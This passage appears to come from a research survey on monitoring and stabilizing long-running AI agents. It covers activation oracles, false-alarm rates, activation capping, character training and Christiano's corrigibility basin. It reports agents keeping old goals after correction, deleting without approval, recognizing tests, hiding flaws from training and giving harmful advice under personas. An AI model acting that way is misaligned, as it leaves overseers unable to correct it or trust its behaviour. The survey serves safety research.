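An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is this model trying to do?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that these oracles match or beat earlier methods at auditing models. Their accuracy can still be low. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles had to name which of 20 secret words a model was hiding, a task with a 5% chance of guessing correctly. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time when it read a layer three-quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% of the time when it read a middle layer. An operator who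 chose the wrong layer would have received fluent answers that were little better than guesses.

Further training can also make an oracle fail to name particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such cases and points out that a concept can be present in the activations even when the oracle can't name it. An oracle's failure to mention deception is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

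*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one model describes an activation in English and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The method needs no list of questions, but training doesn't directly check whether the description is true, so false statements can remain if they help the second model reconstruct the activation.

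False claims do occur in practice. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents changes that reduce them and help the method handle long transcripts better. It also introduces tests of whether the descriptions reveal that a model has invented something or followed a misleading hint. Every test score improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. For now, these descriptions are better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to triggering an automatic shutdown.

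### Asking the agent about its rules

An operator can also interrupt a run at regular intervals and ask the agent what its rules are. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose activations are hidden. It is best to ask a copy of the run and then discard it. Otherwise the question and answer stay in the transcript and may remind the agent of a rule it had lost. That would be a useful intervention but would spoil the measurement.

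*ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in long coding sessions. It asks a model 25 test questions at various points in a session, and asks the same questions after filler text for comparison. A judge scores both sets of answers, and the gap between the scores is the measure of drift. The filler helps separate the effect of the session's content from the effect of a long context. *ContextEcho* also checks whether the model still obeys a simple rule about output format, which a program can verify without a judge.

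*SPASM* (2026) uses a method that requires less computation than a judge and works where none is available. It asks simulated characters the same questions before and during a conversation and measures the distance between the embeddings of their answers. This would be a risky way to detect changes in an agent's rules, since "I may delete files" and "I may not delete files" can have very similar embeddings.

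Test questions should work well when a rule has dropped out of a summary, because asking the agent to state the rule can reveal that it is missing. The question has to be open-ended. "What may you do with the inbox?" is a better test than "Are you allowed to delete emails without permission?", which strongly suggests the answer. Questions work less well for an agent that knows the rule and breaks it anyway, or one that recognizes the test.

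Asking an agent about facts may be even more useful. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) compared what agents believed about their surroundings with the true situation at every step, and found that a wrong belief generally came before the first invalid action. Asking a shop agent how much stock it has, and checking the answer against the inventory, could therefore give advance warning. This requires a reliable record of the true situation, which exists for an inventory but not for most research projects.

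### How many alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks an agent 1,000 times a day and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will raise about ten false alarms a day. If a dangerous change happens once in 100 days and the monitor never misses it, the operator will investigate about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and few people would still read alarms carefully after that many.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor slower to detect a change and more likely to miss one. Requiring two alarms in a row is another option. If checks were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, or one every ten days. But consecutive checks cover largely the same transcript, so a passage that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another, and the real improvement will be smaller.

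Showing that a false-alarm rate is low also takes many healthy runs. If a monitor raises no alarms in n healthy runs, the true rate per run could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. For the 12 healthy runs that Şenol had per model, this upper limit is 22%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 healthy runs without an alarm, and nobody has that many for agents that run for months.

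### Why new behavior is not the same as dangerous behavior

Most of these monitors measure how much an agent has changed, but agents often change for good reasons. A coding agent that finishes its research and starts writing will suddenly use different tools and words. When Gemini 2.0 Flash found that its goods had arrived and resumed selling them, a change-point detector would have flagged the recovery. All ten beehives also had a detectable change point, which in the healthy hives came in October, as the season changed to autumn.

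A change detector can't catch an agent that has broken a rule since its first day, because the agent's behavior hasn't changed. An agent that was already drifting when the operator set the thresholds will look normal for as long as the drift continues. Even a perfect change detector would need a second check on whether the new behavior breaks a rule or causes harm.

For some rules, that second check is easy and needs no statistics. Summer Yue's email agent was not supposed to delete anything without her approval. A program could check each deletion against a list of approved ones before carrying it out, regardless of how unusual the agent's behavior looked.

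## Designing agents whose good behavior is stable

A program that checks every deletion can block a harmful one, but the agent may keep requesting deletions for the rest of the run. A designer would rather have an agent that returns to good behavior by itself after a disturbance. Control engineers have a standard way to prove that a machine does this, but language models are far from any such guarantee.

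### What a guarantee would need

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a number V, computed from the state, that is zero inside the desired region and positive everywhere else. The engineer has to show that every step from outside the region lowers V by at least some fixed amount c:

V(F(s)) ≤ V(s) − c

Since V can't go below zero, a process that starts at s must return to the region within V(s)/c steps, whatever path it takes.

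In the toy equation with h at 0, V can be the distance from −0.86, the resting point that stood for ordinary work. If x starts at −0.1, the distance goes 0.76, 0.71, 0.64, 0.54 and keeps falling, as it does from every negative starting value. If x starts at +0.1, the distance rises from 0.96 to 1.01, because that value lies in the other basin. (The falls become tiny near −0.86 and near the border at 0, so a fixed c requires a small margin around each.)

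Random sampling weakens any guarantee that could be proved. V would only have to fall by c per step on average, and the average time to return would then be at most V(s)/c steps. If an agent starts at V = 12 and V falls by 0.5 per step on average, it would take at most 24 steps on average to return, but it could leave again later.

Nobody can verify even this weaker condition for a language model. It has to hold at every state outside the region, and a model with 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens has 10^500,000 possible contexts. The state also includes websites and other people, and no equation describes how they will behave. Someone would also have to define a number that correctly measures "honest" or "within its instructions" in every state. If another model produced that number, the proof would only show that the other model's score improves.

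Experimenters can measure how often and how fast good behavior returns after a disturbance by comparing how many disturbed and undisturbed copies of a run are following their rules 10, 50 or 200 steps later.

If an agent leaves good behavior with probability p per step and returns with probability r per step, it spends a share p/(p + r) of a long run outside good behavior. With p at 0.2% and r at 1%, that share is 17%. Making returns ten times as likely or departures ten times rarer cuts it to 2%. Rarer departures are better if the agent could delete a mailbox during a single departure, because faster returns don't reduce the number of departures.

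### Changing the software around the model

Most operators can't alter a model's weights or activations, but they do control what it reads.

#### Fresh contexts and pinned instructions

Restarting an agent with an empty transcript removes the recent output it might copy. A guide from the database company MongoDB describes a minimal version called the Ralph Wiggum loop, a script that restarts a coding agent on the same prompt file each cycle. All progress is stored in files, so it survives the restart, but so does any false claim the agent has written there. Şenol's models stayed accurate when they got a correct summary at every turn, but that summary came from an experimenter who knew the truth.

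Compressing an agent's transcript does not have the same effect as starting fresh. *ContextEcho* covers 57 real coding sessions in which the software summarized the transcript 169 times in total. After a summary, the model's answers changed by an average of −0.03 on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like they were. Transcripts from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the model's own session did, so the shift seems to come from having any real agent work in the context, and a summary still contains some of that work.

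Pinning an instruction means storing it outside the transcript and inserting it again after every summary. Pinning has the best experimental support of any software measure, since Chen recorded no violations when the software restored the rule each time. It works for rules the agent has lost, but less well against habits. GPT-5.2, for example, returned to decision trees even though its system prompt forbade them.

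A short reminder also seemed to work on habits. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models became less assistant-like by at least 0.30 points, and a reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all of them close to the top score. However, the reminder included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", and the test included questions such as which programming language the model liked best, so the reminder supplied the answer that the judge would score highly. In separate tests of output format, a reminder that didn't mention the persona worked equally well, so *ContextEcho* describes the effect as a general boost to compliance.

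The size of the original shift is also uncertain. Five judging models gave conflicting results on whether the average change across all 57 sessions was a drift.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes software that detects drift in a coding session and inserts an alert. The alerts made models significantly better at resisting fabrication but had no significant effect on three other behaviors. Even if the alerts had no effect, at least one of four independent comparisons would cross the usual significance threshold by chance about 19% of the time. Models got slightly worse at refusing destructive actions, possibly because the alert described the behavior it warned against. That is a good reason for reminders to describe the desired behavior instead.

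#### Memory checks and rollback

A program that checked each memory write could have rejected Gemini 3.1's warning of "context collapse", because the warning had no evidence behind it.

*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a system built on such checks. The model can only suggest actions. A simulator predicts their consequences, evaluators reject the bad actions, and the software alone selects which action takes effect. The software then compares the prediction with what happened and prompts the model to plan again. Changes to goals, memory and the evaluators themselves must go through the same process.

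The proposal leaves a working version and a benchmark to future work. It also shifts much of the difficulty to the evaluators. A program can easily check whether a note has a source attached, but deciding whether two missed clicks show that "the interface is broken" takes judgment. An evaluator that reads the agent's account of events may repeat the agent's mistake.

Rollback returns an agent to a saved state after something goes wrong. The save has to predate the problem, which often begins before an alarm sounds. If the software saves every 100 steps, an agent enters a loop at step 430, and the alarm sounds at step 510, the latest save, from step 500, already contains the loop. The operator has to go back to step 400.

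Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. An agent restored to a point before it sent a payment may send it again. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, therefore recommends making each step idempotent, so that running it five times has the same effect as running it once. For instance, a payment request can carry a unique key so that the bank ignores duplicates.

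That prevents the duplicate payment, but the agent still doesn't know about the first one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse when their history disagreed with a planning grid, and a careless rollback creates the same kind of disagreement. The State-Aware proposal at least addresses this by requiring recovery to restore the model's next context along with the stored data. Controlled tests would need to compare rollback with a simple restart and count duplicated actions as well as successful recoveries.

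#### Feedback from outside

An agent can't correct a belief if everything it reads comes from itself. Other agents convinced Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine minutes that its adversary was imaginary, and one question stopped a shop agent from selling cars for a dollar. These are single cases, but the principle suggests that long runs should include regular contact with something the agent didn't write, such as an inventory count or a message from a person. This is easy to add, and it is also supported by research on model activations, which finds that the latest outside message strongly affects which persona a model adopts.

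### Holding a model near its assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for the assistant persona inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), then tried to keep the models close to it.

The researchers began with 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each one, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A judging model removed responses that were out of character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each character. They did the same for the model's ordinary behavior.

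Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, showed that these characters differ mainly along one direction, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The ordering was nearly the same in all three models (correlations above 0.92), and the ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

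The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation during ordinary behavior minus its average activation over all the characters. The projection of the model's current activation onto this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behavior by adding a multiple of the axis to the models' activations, a technique called steering. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt a human or nonhuman identity. Extreme steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. This resembles the "spiritual bliss" state, though the researchers did not examine self-play.

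#### Which conversations cause drift

A frontier model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, for up to 15 turns. Besides finding that therapy and philosophy caused drift and that coding and writing mostly didn't, Lu and colleagues examined which messages were responsible:

| Moved the model away from the assistant | Kept it close |
|---|---|
| Demands that it reflect on its own processes | Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist |
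| Demands to describe its experience | Technical questions |
| Requests to write in a particular voice | Editing |
| Emotional disclosures | Practical how-to questions |

The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's earlier position.

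This result bears on whether persona drift is an attractor. If the latest message determines a model's persona, the model isn't stuck, and a change of subject should bring it back. The result isn't conclusive, because users choose their messages in response to the conversation so far. A cleaner test would send the same message after many different conversation histories.

One conversation shows a return of this kind. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it moved far from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about how to research investments, it moved back. When the user then asked about a fake passport, it refused in half of the samples. The researchers call this an "Assistant attractor", but the ordinary questions alone may have caused the return. To show that the persona returns by itself, they would need to continue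 from the point just before those questions with messages that favor neither persona.

Distance from the assistant also predicted harmful answers on the following turn, but only moderately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of character mattered too. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

#### Activation capping

The method for stabilizing the persona sets a minimum for the projection. At each chosen layer, the software changes the activations h as follows:

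h ← h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the min term is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the term is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. Unlike steering, this intervenes only when the projection falls below τ.

The researchers set the threshold τ close to the average projection of an ordinary assistant response, so if the values are spread evenly around that average, capping also adjusts about half of ordinary activity. Capping had to act on several layers at once to have a useful effect (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

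Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. It did not lower performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers had tried many thresholds and layer ranges and picked a combination that did well on these tests, so new tests would probably show a somewhat smaller benefit.

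Without capping, the persona prompts produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers about 26–35% of the time.

The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone badly, this time with capping. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user a "pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and stopped encouraging the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognized the danger and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the users' original messages, so they don't show how the conversations would have gone if the users had responded to the new replies.

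Capping guarantees that the projection at a capped layer won't fall below τ, whatever the context contains. But the guarantee covers only that projection, and an assistant-like agent can still break rules. More than one projection may also be useful. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale, explicitly not as the one true direction of the assistant persona. In *ContextEcho*, long coding sessions changed a model's assistant-like answers, and steering along one tested direction failed to restore them.

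Lu and colleagues tested neither reasoning models nor agents with tools, and 15 turns is short. The obvious next experiment is to apply capping to half the copies of a saved agent, run all of them for thousands of steps, and count the rules each group breaks.

### Can training make a character last?

Capping corrects a model from outside at every token. Training could in principle make the model return to its intended character without that correction.

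Some evidence suggests that trained characters already outlast characters set by a prompt. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with assigned personas in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The personas faded, and each model's replies became more like the ones it gives without a persona. So a prompted character drifts toward the trained default, at least when the conversation doesn't itself shift that default.

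*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for changing a model's default character. The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements describing a character, such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant. A larger model answered questions in that character, and they trained a small model to prefer those answers over its own. The small model then wrote reflections on its new character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on both. Such conversations drew other models away from ordinary assistance, but here the researchers used them to reinforce a chosen character.

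One test of how firmly the character held was to tell the models to stop role-playing and show their real identity. On average, a classifier recognized the character in the replies more often when models had been trained to have it than when they had received it through a prompt or steering.

Another of their tests resembles a perturbation. The original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more", so the preceding text favored the old persona. The scores for recognizing the new character were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 for the three models, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for versions trained without the reflections and self-play. The extra training helped the models return to the new character after text in the old style, but the test covered only one reply, and all three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

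*OSPD* (2026) tests persistence over more turns. It trains models to play characters using long conversations that the models generate themselves, up to 40 turns in the later stage. These are its scores for how consistent the character remained:

| Training method | At 10 turns | At 60 turns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning over several turns | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
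| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |

The differences are small at the start and large at the end, so a short test would have missed most of the benefit. The paper's explanation is that training a model on its own long conversations exposes it to its own small mistakes and teaches it to recover from them, whereas training only on perfect examples does not. This is plausible, and the method would be worth trying on agents. However, the model trained on its own conversations still lost consistency between 10 and 60 turns, and nobody knows whether the decline levels off over a run of thousands of steps.

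The evidence for commercial models is indirect. In September 2026, *ContextEcho* added newer models and found a large shift for Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points), almost none for GPT-6, and an intermediate shift for Claude Fable 5.1. The score falls when a model names a favorite programming language, which a developer who wants a curious, open assistant might not object to, so these results don't establish that Anthropic's character training failed. A better test of character training would measure whether honesty and respect for instructions persist through a long session.

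### The corrigibility basin

Over months, developers retrain and redesign a model, increasingly with help from AI systems. In this process, unlike in a single run, the state is the system's design, and each step is a round of changes to it. Christiano (2017) argued in *Corrigibility* that good behavior could be stable across such changes.

An agent is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Christiano argues that an agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it would know that the overseer wants the approximation improved. It would therefore help repair its own flaws, and each version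 would be closer to what people want than the last.

If this is right, developers don't have to specify human values exactly. They only have to get close enough for the process to pull the system the rest of the way, so Christiano describes corrigibility as having a broad basin of attraction. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

Christiano thinks it is fairly easy to get an agent close enough to corrigibility, because it needs little understanding of people to predict that they don't want to be lied to or that they want the off switch to work. But he says the agent has to accept correction because the overseer wants that now. If it accepts correction only to serve long-term values it believes they share, a slight difference in those values could make them adversaries. He also grants that the argument is informal, that some small changes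 could still push an agent out of that range, and that corrigibility learned in training is vulnerable to training failures.

#### Objections and replies

Max Harms, in *0. CAST* (2024), accepts that such a basin exists but denies that corrigibility will emerge by itself from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal. Almost any other goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal after someone shuts it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from the same problem.

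Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) criticizes the repair process. Gillen compares it to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak that appears there. After that, they learn nothing about storms from further tests, and only a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake can help.

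Suppose a design has 100 flaws, of which 90 show up in tests and 10 appear only under conditions that no test reproduces. If each round of repairs fixes half of the remaining visible flaws, about three visible flaws and all 10 hidden ones remain after five rounds. Developers who used the number of failed tests as their Lyapunov function would see it fall in every round, while the system settled at a point that was still dangerous. Gillen adds that training against a visible flaw may remove only the evidence of it, which would leave the flaw hidden.

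One reader suggested that the agent could report trouble as it enters the new conditions, before its behavior has changed much. Gillen agreed that this could work for gradual changes, such as an agent's growing awareness that it knows more than its overseer. But other changes are sudden. For example, someone who realizes that a habit doesn't serve their goals may drop it without a long period of doubt in which to warn anyone. Another reader answered that people often leave a religion in stages, having doubts along the way, and Gillen accepted that an overseer could sometimes notice such a process and intervene.

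Gillen also agrees that better interpretability would improve the odds, but expects the improvement to run out quickly. The dispute is therefore about how many flaws stay hidden until conditions change and how much warning they give, which neither side has measured. Gillen's estimate is based on imagining many ways a design could pass its tests and fail later, an exercise that Gillen acknowledges can exaggerate the risk.

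A separate objection is that even if an agent reliably settles into deferring to its overseer, the result may be bad. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that people's preferences may be mistaken, including their preferences about whether to listen to criticism, so an agent that defers perfectly to them could help them make their mistakes permanent. One reader replied that corrigibility at least aims to avoid locking in wrong preferences, but the essay's author doubted that it would succeed if the overseer doesn't want to reconsider.

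None of this helps much in predicting how an agent will behave during a single run. A thoroughly corrigible agent could still spend 84 days announcing the same weather, although it would not resist being corrected.

### When stability gets in the way of correction

An agent receives a correction the same way it receives other disturbances, as new text that could change what it is doing. Measures that make a pattern of behavior robust can therefore make the agent resist its operator's corrections as well as an attacker's messages.

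One of the eleven characters in the character training experiments of Maiya and colleagues was a saboteur that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner, and their robustness scores average over all eleven. A method that helps a kind assistant ignore an instruction to break character could do the same for the saboteur. Rollback can also undo a legitimate update, and an agent with a pinned instruction keeps receiving it even after it has become wrong. Menon and colleagues saw the same problem without any special stabilizing method when Qwen3-235B kept its old goal after the system prompt had changed.

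A test that measured only how often an agent returns to its earlier behavior would reward it for ignoring its operator's corrections. Experimenters should give some copies of the same run planted text from a web page and others a genuine correction from the operator, and report the results separately. A good agent would return to its earlier behavior after the planted text and adopt the new behavior after the correction.

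Christiano's proposal would avoid the conflict by making acceptance of correction the stable pattern. But anyone who can pass for the operator could then redirect the agent, so corrections need a channel that web pages, customers and other agents can't write to. An order to stop is the most urgent correction, and the software can carry it out by ending the run without involving the model.
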